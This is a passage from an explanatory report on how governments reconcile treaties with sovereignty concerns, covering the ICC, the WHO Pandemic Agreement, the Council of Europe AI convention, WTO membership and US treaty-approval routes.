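The court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, under rules that members added later, aggression. It can act if the crime took place on a member's territory or if the accused is a member's national, and the UN Security Council can refer other cases. A member state can ask for an investigation, and the prosecutor can start one without a referral if a panel of judges agrees. The Security Council can suspend an investigation for 12 months at a time.

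National courts have priority. The court must turn down a case if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated it and decided not to prosecute, unless that state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. A state counts as unwilling if it is shielding the suspect, delaying without justification, or holding proceedings that are neither independent nor intended to bring the suspect to justice. It counts as unable if its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it cannot obtain the accused or the evidence.

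Under this rule, known as complementarity, a government with honest, working courts can keep its own cases, which answers much of the objection to foreign judges. The government still loses control in one respect, because the court itself decides whether a national investigation was genuine.

### The French ruling and amendment

President Jacques Chirac and Prime Minister Lionel Jospin, who came from rival parties, jointly asked France's Constitutional Council in December 1998 whether the constitution allowed ratification of the Rome Statute. The Council's *Decision no. 98-408 DC of 22 January 1999* (1999) identified which of the International Criminal Court's powers the constitution permitted.

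| Power of the court | Compatible with the constitution? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a case that France is unwilling to prosecute | Yes | The criteria are objective and exhaustive, and France must carry out its treaties in good faith |
| Trying a case if French courts have collapsed | Yes | This does not infringe the essential conditions of national sovereignty |
| Trying the president, ministers or members of parliament | No | The constitution gives them immunities or special courts |
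| Demanding a suspect whom a French amnesty or time limit protects | No | France might have to surrender the suspect although it was neither unwilling nor unable to prosecute |
| Interviewing witnesses or examining public places in France without French officials | No | Only French authorities may normally carry out such acts in France |

The Council also held that France's obligations would not depend on whether other members kept theirs. French law normally gives a treaty priority over statutes only if the other party also applies it. The judges gave more weight to protecting basic rights than to the objection that other states might not comply.

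Two of the three conflicts concerned the general principle of national sovereignty, so neither could be resolved by rewriting a particular article, as Vidalies (1999) explained in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a report for the National Assembly. The government instead proposed a single new article, under which France "may recognise" the court's jurisdiction as provided in the treaty signed on 18 July 1998. The date limited parliament's acceptance to that version of the treaty, and Vidalies concluded that later changes to the Rome Statute could require another constitutional amendment.

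Parliament completed the amendment in the summer of 1999, and France ratified the statute in June 2000.

### Germany's amendment and the French opt-out

Germany faced a narrower conflict. Article 16 of its Basic Law prohibited extraditing any German to another country, which would have prevented it from surrendering German suspects to the court. In late 2000 the German parliament amended the article to allow extradition to an international court or another EU member, as long as the rule of law is observed there. Germany ratified the statute days later. In 2002 it also added the court's main crimes to German law, which made the court less likely to find Germany unable to try a German.

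A Belgian legal opinion of April 1999, held in the Legal Tools database, pointed out that a minister's or legislator's vote or stated opinion might be a crime under the Rome Statute, although the Belgian constitution protected both. Belgium still ratified the statute in 2000, without first changing its constitution.

France kept one protection for its soldiers under Article 124 of the statute, which let a new member refuse the court's jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. The French government worried about politically motivated complaints against troops on peacekeeping missions, because a single act can be a war crime, whereas genocide and crimes against humanity involve a wider pattern or intent. Brana (2000), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, objected that the court's jurisdiction was already too limited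 to justify the opt-out. Colombia was the only other country to use it, and France gave it up in 2008, a year early. The temporary exemption seems to have reassured the French government while doing the court little harm.

### Why they amended instead of refusing

The governments wanted to join the International Criminal Court. In *Projet de loi constitutionnelle*, the French government's bill to amend the constitution, Jospin and Guigou (1999) argued that France should overcome the constitutional obstacles because the court would protect human dignity and help maintain peace. France had helped write the court's statute and had amended its constitution for two European treaties in the 1990s, so deputies were used to the procedure.

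The statute also forbids reservations, apart from the war crimes opt-out. Governments therefore could not use the American Senate's usual method of attaching protective terms, and one that found a constitutional conflict had to amend its constitution, ratify despite the conflict, or stay out. Amendment was realistic in France, where it took three-fifths of the votes in a joint session of parliament, and in Germany, where it took two-thirds of both houses. Neither country needed a referendum. The US constitution is much harder to change because most of the states must also agree.

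The most important factor was probably that France had to give up little. Vidalies thought the amnesty problem very hypothetical, since amnesty laws generally exclude the worst crimes. He described the arrangement as more a sharing of powers than a transfer. The European army would have changed the day-to-day command of French soldiers, whereas a French government could expect never to surrender anyone to The Hague. The two episodes therefore do not show that French legislators had become less attached to sovereignty by 1999.

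### The American signature and its repudiation

The United States had a similar worry about its soldiers, but its Senate never voted on the Rome Statute. President Clinton signed the treaty on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature, but recommended that his successor not send it to the Senate until its flaws had been dealt with. On 6 May 2002 George W. Bush's administration told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join and had no legal obligations arising from the signature.

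That August Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act. It bars most American cooperation with the court, and at first it also restricted military aid to many of the court's members. It authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans whom the court detains.

Americans could still be prosecuted for crimes on a member's territory even though the United States had stayed out of the court. As a non-member, the United States also could not use the opt-out, which was the statute's best protection for soldiers. Until France gave up the opt-out in 2008, a French soldier accused of a war crime in a member state was outside the court's jurisdiction, but an American accused of the same act there was not.

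American governments have since pressured the International Criminal Court. In October 2026 Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands rejected new US sanctions against it, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026). They acknowledged that the court had taken steps to keep operating but said the sanctions could still seriously hinder its work.

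### Leaving the court

A member can leave the court by notifying the UN Secretary-General, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both after the prosecutor had begun examining alleged crimes there. The court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte, who had withdrawn the country from the court, and sent him to The Hague.

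Governments continue to withdraw from the International Criminal Court. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving. Venezuela followed in July 2026, calling the court geographically biased, according to Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026).

Hungary started to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) and then changed course. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom Hungary was obliged to arrest under an ICC warrant. Parliament approved the withdrawal that May by 134 votes to 37, as VietNamNet's *Hungary không rút khỏi ICC* reports. It was due to take effect on 2 June 2026.

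Orbán lost power in the spring of 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, announced on 22 May, eleven days before the deadline, that Hungary would stay. His government told the foreign minister to revoke the notice and ordered a bill to repeal the withdrawal law, according to Știrile ProTV's *Peter Magyar repară stricăciunile lui Viktor Orban*. Hungary remains a member, and Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary's Recommitment to ICC* (2026) urged the European Union to use the reversal to strengthen support for the court elsewhere. The one-year notice period gave Hungarian voters time to change their government before the withdrawal could take effect. If the treaty had allowed immediate exit, Magyar would have had to ask parliament to approve rejoining.

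## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention

The drafters of two recent treaties tried to pre-empt sovereignty objections by limiting the international body's powers in the text. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. A year earlier, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. Neither treaty had taken effect by December 2026.

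### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

Governments negotiated the Pandemic Agreement after rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. The text that WHO members adopted (WHO 2025) requires each party to plan how to prevent and detect outbreaks, strengthen its health system and medicines regulator, and promote research and production in developing countries. Many of these duties apply only "subject to the availability of resources" or in accordance with national law, so a government could do little and still plausibly claim to comply.

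The agreement is more specific about sharing pathogens. Article 12 sets up a system in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and would receive some of the resulting medical products in return. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of its output of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its output and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. Manufacturers would make these commitments in binding contracts with the WHO.

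Oversight of governments would be light. They would report to a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting at which each party has one vote. A separate mechanism, which Article 19 requires to be "non-adversarial, non-punitive", would consider the reports and make non-binding recommendations. The agreement provides for no inspectors, and an arbitrator could hear a dispute only if the governments involved agreed in writing. A party could attach reservations compatible with the agreement's purpose, and after two years it could leave on one year's notice.

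### The clause on lockdowns

During the negotiations, campaigners and politicians in several countries claimed that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. The claims were exaggerated, but they had some basis in early proposals. Governments were also negotiating changes to the International Health Regulations, which already require nearly every country to report serious outbreaks. One proposal would have removed the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations, and another would have committed states to following them in an emergency. Negotiators dropped both. According to the Irish outlet Gript, criticism from member states and legal observers led to the removal of contested provisions from later drafts.

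Article 22 of the Pandemic Agreement also states that nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's secretariat, including its Director-General, authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. It specifically rules out any power to make countries ban or accept travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns.

This clause denies the WHO a power that no other article had granted, so its legal value is in preventing a later argument that some vague duty implies that power. It protects against such an argument better than the understanding US senators attached to the disability convention, which stated that the convention's experts could not compel the United States to act. Other governments can dispute one country's understanding, whereas every party to the Pandemic Agreement would have accepted Article 22.

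The clause does not mention the Conference of the Parties, which has some power to make rules. The conference can adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote, but these bind only the parties that accept them. For annexes on procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters, it can instead choose a procedure under which a new annex binds every party that does not object within six months. A government that stayed silent could become bound by rules its parliament had never considered. This power is narrow, but legislators worried about outside rule-making would find more to examine in it than in the secretariat's powers.

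### The vote and the unfinished annex

WHO members usually adopt texts by consensus, but Slovakia, whose prime minister Robert Fico had criticised COVID-19 vaccines, insisted on a vote on the Pandemic Agreement. In committee on 19 May 2025, 124 countries voted for the agreement and none voted against it. Eleven abstained, including Slovakia, Italy, Poland, Russia, Israel and Iran. Italy said it had abstained to reaffirm states' sovereignty over public health. The full World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

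Negotiators had reached agreement partly by postponing the hardest question, how to share pathogens and medical products. Those rules will go in an annex, and under Article 31 no country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. Members missed their first deadline in May 2026 and agreed to seek another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March, aiming to finish by May 2027.

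As of December 2026, the Pandemic Agreement had no signatories or ratifications. It would take effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, warned that reaching 60 could take years.

The dispute over the annex is mainly about what countries get in return for sharing pathogens. Developed countries want researchers and companies to be able to use the genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymity would make it hard to establish which companies had used a sequence and owed something for it, so developing countries could hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines it made possible. Requiring users to register and sign contracts, however, could slow research at the start of an outbreak.

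In September, WHO member states were also still discussing more basic points: which pathogens the system should cover, what a government must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

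Sovereignty matters in this dispute too, but here it supports a demand for stronger obligations. Article 12 recognises states' sovereign right over their biological resources, and developing countries can rely on it to insist on payment or medicines in exchange for samples. Article 22 does not help settle the dispute, because neither side is mainly worried that the WHO might order a lockdown.

### The American response

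Republicans in Congress worried that President Biden would join the Pandemic Agreement without asking the Senate. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators wrote to him that they would regard any such agreement as a treaty requiring two-thirds approval. That September the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the No WHO Pandemic Preparedness Treaty Without Senate Approval Act, which would have made that a legal requirement, but the Senate did not vote on it.

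The bill resembled the part of the Bricker amendment that would have limited executive agreements. The bill's supporters had a reasonable concern, because presidents now rarely submit treaties to the Senate. But the dispute was between the president and the Senate, so limiting the WHO's powers could not have settled it.

On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, so American officials took no part in the final talks. The United States had joined the WHO in 1948 through a joint resolution of Congress. It says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). A later president could still join the Pandemic Agreement without rejoining the WHO, because Article 31 opens the agreement to all states.

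In July 2025 the Trump administration also rejected the amended International Health Regulations, which WHO members had adopted in June 2024. The amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and set up a committee to help governments carry out the regulations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the changes would interfere with the country's right to make its own health policy. They overstated what was in the amendments, which did not let the WHO order a government to do anything.

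They had a better argument about how the regulations are amended. An amendment binds every member that does not reject it before a deadline, whereas the Pandemic Agreement binds only states that ratify it. The amendment process is therefore closer to outside rule-making, but a government can still easily refuse, as the United States did by sending its rejection a day before the deadline. Canada accepted the amendments, and they took effect there on 19 May 2026.

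### Whether the clause won anyone over

There is little evidence that Article 22 changed any opponent's mind. The draft already included a version of it by spring 2024, when the Republican senators wrote to Biden, and less than a year later Trump ordered US negotiators to leave the talks. Italy and Slovakia abstained even though the final text contained it. The Canadian outlet Rebel News, a persistent critic of the WHO, describes the clause accurately but still objects to the agreement.

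Rebel News's main complaint is that Canadian MPs would not get a vote. The government has said it will decide whether to sign and ratify only once the annex is complete, and that it would then put any signed treaty before Parliament. Under Canadian policy, treaties normally stay before Parliament for at least 21 sitting days, but the cabinet decides whether to ratify them. The complaint is fair, but it concerns Canada's own procedure, so only Canada can resolve it.

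The clause may have kept undecided governments from becoming opponents, though this effect is harder to observe. It gave ministers a short answer to voters who asked about lockdowns, and no country voted against the agreement. But many governments had supported the treaty from the start, and those with the strongest objections could safely abstain because adoption bound nobody. Ratification debates would test the clause better, but none can begin until the annex is ready.

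### What the AI convention requires

On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted its framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's members negotiated the text with the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

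Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must make sure that AI systems are compatible with human rights from design to retirement. They must assess the risks, take measures that match the severity and likelihood of harm, and protect elections and democratic institutions. They must also give people a way to complain when an AI system has significantly affected their rights, and set up independent national bodies to supervise compliance. The convention sets no limits on how powerful a model may be.

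The United States and some other non-European governments wanted the convention to cover only public authorities, while other negotiators wanted the same rules to apply to private companies. Under the compromise in Article 3, the convention's main rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

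*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records how three parties and signatories have used this choice. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, the detailed regulation it passed in 2024. A state that chose other measures would still have to pursue the convention's purpose, but it could decide what was enough, so a company might face very different rules from one member to the next.

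The convention also contains three exemptions:

- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international human rights law.
- National defence is outside its scope.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

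The third exemption matters most for frontier AI, because a company could train a dangerous model and use it in its own research before releasing it. Whether the convention applied would then depend on how a government interpreted "testing" and "available for use".

The convention also addresses American concerns about the states' powers. A federal country can reserve the right to carry it out in line with the division of powers between its central government and its states. The convention allows no other reservations.

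A Conference of the Parties would oversee the convention, and each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference would have no inspectors and could not impose penalties. It would discuss how to interpret and carry out the convention, and might develop shared expectations of what parties should do. The convention has no court of its own, but this matters less for the Council of Europe's members, because the European Court of Human Rights can already hear complaints that a government's use of AI has violated someone's rights. The United States, Canada and Japan are outside that court's jurisdiction.

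### Many signatures and one ratification

The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention on 23 October 2026. Ten of them, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, had signed on the first day, 5 September 2024.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
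| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| European Union | Signed for the EU as a whole |

Only the EU had ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU completed ratification on 15 May 2026. The vote shows broad support for the convention, but it is weak evidence that the parliament would accept new constraints, because the EU planned to meet its obligations regarding companies mainly through an existing law.

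The AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. According to LexBlog, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more countries had ratified it the day after the October list, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

The EU's role also makes the target harder to reach. The EU acts for its 27 member states, so their agreement counts as a single ratification, and it doesn't count towards the three needed from Council of Europe members. Those three must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members. Fifteen of them have signed, so enough states could still ratify to meet the requirement.

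President Biden's administration signed the convention but did not send it to the Senate, and Trump had apparently not sent it either by August 2026. The United States was still listed as a signatory in October 2026, and the Dutch database recorded no American renunciation. Trump's officials are hostile to international control over AI, so ratification under him is unlikely, although the convention's conference would have no authority to control American companies.

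### Empty text or foundation

Critics argue that negotiators removed too much to win signatures. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) expects the convention's exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effectiveness. This criticism is strongest for frontier AI, because private companies build the most capable models and governments increasingly treat those models as a national security matter.

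The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far serves mainly to express support for a principle. A government gains a good reputation by signing and does not have to change its laws at once. Like any signatory, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but that duty would be difficult to breach under a text this flexible.

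Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. Hoxtell also says the convention's general, technology-neutral principles make it more robust, since they should outlast changes in AI that would make detailed rules obsolete. According to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*, when North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system. His government still planned a legal review before ratifying.

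Filkov's comment suggests that the flexibility helped attract signatures, but it has not yet produced many ratifications. Portfolio gives two possible reasons. Parliamentary approval, legal reviews and new domestic rules take time even when nobody objects. Some governments may also hesitate because ratification would bring the conference into being, and the conference's interpretations could gradually define what the convention requires of them. This concern is plausible and resembles the American objection to the disability committee, but no government has given it as a reason for waiting. A simpler explanation is that a state loses nothing by delay. American exporters would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no company loses a market because its government has not ratified the AI convention.

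Governments have successfully built on a weak treaty before. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which limited them, and the US Senate approved it 83 to 0 in 1988. But the protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute for their most capable models, so a protocol limiting those models would probably meet much more resistance.

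The AI convention would also need more than an extra set of limits. The body that some campaigners want for frontier AI would have to examine models before release and gain access to private companies, and might have to deal with military projects. The convention exempts much of this or leaves it to each country to decide. An amendment would take effect only after every party had accepted it, so one reluctant member could preserve the exemptions. Willing countries could instead negotiate a separate protocol, but it would need its own ratifications, and legislators would face the questions about inspectors and secrets that the convention's drafters avoided.

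## The World Trade Organization and other agreements approved without two-thirds of the Senate

The United States joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose judges can rule against American laws, without submitting a treaty to the Senate. Instead, Congress approved membership in 1994 by simple majorities in both houses, through what American lawyers call a congressional-executive agreement. This procedure avoids the two-thirds rule that kept the United States out of the League of Nations, but it also requires the consent of the House of Representatives, and an earlier trade organisation had failed to win approval this way.

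### The organisation Congress never voted on

In 1948 governments meeting in Havana completed a charter for an International Trade Organization. Truman (1949) asked Congress to authorise American membership. British ministers were waiting to see what Congress did before they ratified. In *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation* (1949), the Board of Trade told them to expect a vote on a joint resolution of both houses that summer.

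The charter never came to a vote. Protectionists opposed it, as did some supporters of free trade who disliked the version adopted in Havana. By the end of 1950, the Truman administration had given up on it because of domestic opposition, according to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*. Britain then dropped the charter too. In *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* commented that the organisation could have no real meaning without the United States.

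Governments were left with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which President Truman had accepted under existing trade law. Its panels could hear disputes, but any member, including the losing country, could block a ruling. The United States won most of its cases but often gained nothing from them. For example, European governments repeatedly refused to comply with rulings on soybeans. American negotiators therefore wanted binding rulings when the Uruguay Round of trade talks began in 1986.

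### Objections from left and right

Under the WTO agreement, a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Either side can first appeal on points of law to an Appellate Body of seven judges. A losing country must change its policy or negotiate compensation. If it does neither, the winner may impose trade sanctions.

Opponents from both ends of American politics included the former independent presidential candidate Ross Perot, the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the trade union leader Lane Kirkland. Critics warned that the WTO could treat American labour, safety or environmental laws as trade barriers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade Pact Wins Dole’s Support* (1994).

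Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the claim that the WTO threatened American sovereignty "a red herring", because the United States could disregard any ruling and Congress could override any international obligation with a later statute (Dole 1994, *GATT Vote*). He was more concerned that WTO judges would exceed their powers, since they had no tradition of judicial restraint and the United States could no longer block a bad decision.

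The law approving the agreement addressed the legal side of the first complaint. Under the U.S. Code, no provision of the agreements has effect if it conflicts with federal law, and the act does not change laws on health, the environment or worker safety unless it specifically says so. Private parties cannot sue under the agreements. Only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for breaching them, and the court must not defer to the WTO's ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade* (2009) explains that a WTO ruling against a federal law changes nothing until Congress or the executive acts.

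These provisions protect Congress's legal freedom, but they cannot stop other countries from retaliating when Congress uses it. In 2015 the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to impose about $1 billion a year in sanctions over an American law requiring shops to label where beef and pork came from. Congress repealed those requirements within weeks. Borah had warned in 1919 that Congress would keep a right to refuse the League but would not dare to use it, and his warning largely fits this case. But the pressure came from lost exports, and Congress could decide for itself whether the labels were worth that loss.

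### Fast track and the votes of 1994

The Senate had agreed in advance not to change the terms. In June 1993 it voted 76 to 16 to apply the "fast track" procedure to the Uruguay Round, according to Public Citizen's *Final Senate Vote on 1993 Fast Track*. Under this procedure, both houses vote yes or no on a bill they cannot amend. Senators therefore could not attach reservations to the trade agreement the way Lodge had to the Treaty of Versailles.

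The agreement still needed 60 senators to waive the Senate's deficit rules, because lower tariffs would cost the Treasury about $40 billion over ten years. Dole was receiving 2,000 calls a day about the agreement, and the White House counted perhaps two dozen undecided senators.

On 23 November 1994 Dole announced his support in return for the Clinton administration's promise to back a law creating a commission of five American judges to review WTO rulings against the United States. If the commission found three times that the WTO had exceeded its authority, Congress could vote on leaving. In *Remarks on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Clinton (1994) presented the understanding as reaffirming American sovereignty.

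The House approved the agreement on 29 November by 288 votes to 146, and the Senate on 1 December by 76 to 24. Voteview's *Key Vote 103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 723* shows that the Senate's budget waiver passed more narrowly, by 68 to 32. White House officials had estimated that Dole's support could bring six to 12 votes. The waiver needed 60 votes, so it would have passed without six of its supporters but failed without 12. Senator Charles Grassley later said that the deal had made it possible for a number of senators to vote yes.

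Since 76 senators voted for the agreement, it might also have passed as a treaty. But senators could then have proposed amendments and reservations to a text that more than 100 governments had spent seven years negotiating. The choice of route probably mattered more because it protected the text than because it required fewer votes.

Congress never passed the bill to create Dole's commission. At a hearing in May 1995, the policymaking body of the federal courts opposed assigning appeals judges to the commission, partly because their courts were already overloaded (the Senate Finance Committee's *World Trade Organization (WTO) Dispute Settlement Review Commission Act* (1996)). When a House member revived the plan in 2000, the Clinton administration called it unnecessary because WTO panels had mostly ruled for the United States, according to a report carried by IATP, an American institute that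 studies farming and trade. Dole had settled for a promise of later legislation, so he had no leverage over the administration once the vote was over. The Senate's conditions on chemical weapons, by contrast, were part of its consent.

### A vote on leaving every five years

Congress kept a chance to reconsider membership every five years, when the US Trade Representative must report on its costs and benefits. Under the U.S. Code's *Review of participation in WTO*, any member of Congress can then propose a joint resolution withdrawing approval. A committee can hold the resolution for at most 45 days. The Senate can pass it by a simple majority after no more than 20 hours of debate, though the president can veto it.

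The House rejected resolutions to withdraw Congress's approval of the WTO agreement by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Members introduced others in 2020, but neither house voted on them, and the House suspended its special procedure for considering them for the rest of that Congress. Another member introduced one in April 2025. The United States was still taking part in WTO meetings in November 2026.

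A successful resolution would end Congress's approval, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the law does not require the president to send the six months' notice needed to withdraw from the WTO. The procedure's main value may be political, since supporters can tell doubtful legislators that they are not consenting forever. The large House majorities against leaving suggest that exporters' interest in foreign markets outweighed the sovereignty objection each time the House voted.

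### How the United States disabled the appeal court

The executive branch has also withdrawn consent by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. WTO members appoint its judges by consensus, so a single government can stop an appointment. President Obama's administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and President Trump's then blocked every appointment. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. President Biden continued the block, and a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS argues that he did more to weaken the WTO than Trump had in his first term.

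A government that loses before a WTO panel can now block the ruling by appealing to a court that cannot hear cases. Diplomats call this an "appeal into the void", and Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counted 25 such appeals. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, but even if Brazil wins, the United States could block the ruling in the same way.

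At the same meeting, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again, saying it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body creating rights and obligations that members never negotiated (the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)). The count comes from the US government, which is a frequent litigant and has an interest in complaining about its losses. Still, Dole thought this objection had substance in 1994.

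WTO members still use the dispute system and have brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Some members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, set up a substitute appeal system in 2020, but it covers only governments that join it.

The United States has consented to WTO membership for more than 30 years, but it consented to binding judgments for less than 25. Congress never voted to end its consent to binding judgments. A president could have blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in the same way if the Senate had approved a treaty in 1994, so the method of approval does not explain the change.

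### Four ways to make a commitment

A president can also make some commitments without a new vote in Congress. An executive agreement, which rests on authority the president already has, binds the country under international law, while a political commitment creates no legal duty.

| Route | Votes needed | Legal force | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | Binds internationally; some treaties need a further law to take effect at home | Presidents have left without a vote, after any notice the treaty requires |
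| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, and the president's signature | Binds internationally; Congress can pass the domestic law at the same time | Presidents have given notice alone, but only Congress can repeal the domestic law |
| Executive agreement | None beyond any earlier authority | Binds internationally; cannot override a federal statute | The next president can give notice |
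| Political commitment | None | Not legally binding | Immediate |

The second route requires simple majorities to pass a bill, but senators can normally prolong debate until 60 of them vote to end it. That is only seven fewer votes than a treaty needs if all 100 senators vote. Fast track removes this obstacle for trade agreements, but Congress has let the president's authority to use it lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*.

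### The WHO, missiles and the climate

In June 1948, Congress authorised Truman by joint resolution to join the World Health Organization. The WHO's constitution contained no right to leave, so Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, with that year's dues paid in full. It added an understanding that membership did not commit the United States to pass any particular law. The other members accepted these terms. Trump gave notice in 2020, but Biden cancelled it before the year was up. The withdrawal that Trump ordered in 2025 went ahead without a vote in Congress.

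President Richard Nixon sent Congress two arms agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972. The Senate approved a treaty limiting missile defences, while both houses approved an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Because the freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, Congress added a request, proposed by Senator Henry Jackson, that a future treaty not leave the United States with inferior forces. When the interim agreement expired in 1977, each government said it would keep observing the limits during further talks, which replaced a legal obligation with a political commitment. The missile defence treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew from it without a vote in Congress.

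President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 as an executive agreement. Countries choose their own emission targets under it and have no legal duty to meet them. American negotiators insisted on non-binding targets, and had a "shall" changed to "should" late in the talks, because binding targets would have strengthened the case for a Senate vote. Trump withdrew the United States in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved as a treaty.

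A two-thirds vote therefore gives no legal guarantee that a president will not withdraw, though it may indicate broader support. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that American treaties tend to outlast executive agreements, but that may be because presidents choose the treaty form for commitments they already expect to last. Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal by law. A December 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

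### The statute on limiting armaments

Nixon needed Congress's approval for the interim agreement because of a 1961 law. The law now bars the government from obligating the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or further legislation. Congress added the quoted words in 1994, so minor limits no longer need either.

The law would apply to an AI agreement only if the agreement creates an obligation, so a voluntary pledge not to train certain models would fall outside it. It is harder to say whether an AI model counts as an armament. A general-purpose model that a company sells to the public is not an obvious example, and a nearby section on arms control information lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments. This suggests that Congress did not regard every militarily useful technology as an armament,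 although the two sections serve different purposes.

An agreement that limited AI in weapons, or stopped the armed forces from training powerful models, would have a much stronger connection to the statute. MIRI's draft treaty would probably qualify because its limits on training would apply to military projects too. The certification system that Trager and colleagues propose probably would not qualify because it excludes military AI. A cap on private companies alone would fall between the two, since it could deprive the Pentagon of models it planned to buy. A president could argue that such a cap limits a commercial product, while opponents could reply that its military effect is what matters.

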